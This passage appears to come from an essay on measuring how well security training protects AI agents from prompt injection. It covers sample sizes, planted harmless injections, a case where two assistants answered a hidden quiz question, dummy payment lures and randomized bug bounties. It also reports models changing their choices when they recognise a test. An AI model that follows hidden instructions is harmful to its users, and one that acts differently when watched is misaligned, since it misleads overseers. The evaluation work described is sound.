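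Such a comparison needs many runs. Suppose the latest round of training lowers the attack success rate from 2% to 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs about 2,300 attacked runs in each group. If one run in 10,000 contains an attack, each group needs about 23 million runs. A large developer might have that many, but it would also need a reliable way to find the attacks and determine which succeeded.

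Developers can test deployed agents with harmless injections instead of waiting for real attacks. In Howard (2026), *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, the assistants Claude and Codex each received an algebra quiz with a sixth question that software could read but a person looking at the page could not see. Both noticed something odd about the document but solved the extra question anyway. With customers' permission, a developer could plant similarly harmless instructions in real documents, such as a request to include a certain word in a reply, and count how many its agents read and how many they followed.

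This method also keeps the customer's real tools, data and harness, and gives the model fewer reasons to suspect a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic's general safety audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 found signs that recognizing a test affected the model's choices in 43% of transcripts, up from 32% for Opus 5. Anthropic gave little indication of how large the effect on behavior was. Mythos 5.2 has the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released to all users in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The audit did not specifically test resistance to injections, so the 43% figure can't be used to correct an attack success rate.

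To measure the effect of training, the developer can run an untrained copy of the agent on the same tasks, with simulated tools so that its actions have no real consequences. Suppose the developer plants injections in 1,000 tasks. Both copies follow the injection in 35 tasks, only the untrained copy does in 85, and only the trained copy does in 5. Training then reduces the rate from 12% to 4%, or by 8 percentage points. If the tasks are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 6.2 to 9.8 points. The developer can therefore estimate the effect fairly precisely with 1,000 planted injections, for those workflows and that kind of injection.

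The drawback of harmless instructions is that an agent that agrees to add a word to a reply might still refuse to send money. The developer could instead plant a realistic payment lure and replace the attacker's account with a dummy one, so that no money moves. This would bring the test closer to known attacks, but it would not cover undiscovered ones.

Newly discovered attacks can also provide evidence if the developer tests them before adding them to the training data. It can run each attack against the current agent and a copy without the security training, and record both results. Over time, these records would show how well the training protects against attacks that appeared after it ended, though they would overrepresent attacks that are easy to notice.

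Live bug bounties can test agents against attackers who adapt. In earlier system cards, Anthropic reported results from a bounty in which participants attacked its latest model directly, and in July it was preparing one for Opus 5. If the organizers randomly gave participants a copy with or without security training, and didn't reveal which, they could measure how much the training helps against such attackers. But participants pursue whatever the bounty rewards, so their choice of targets wouldn't reliably show what criminals will attack.
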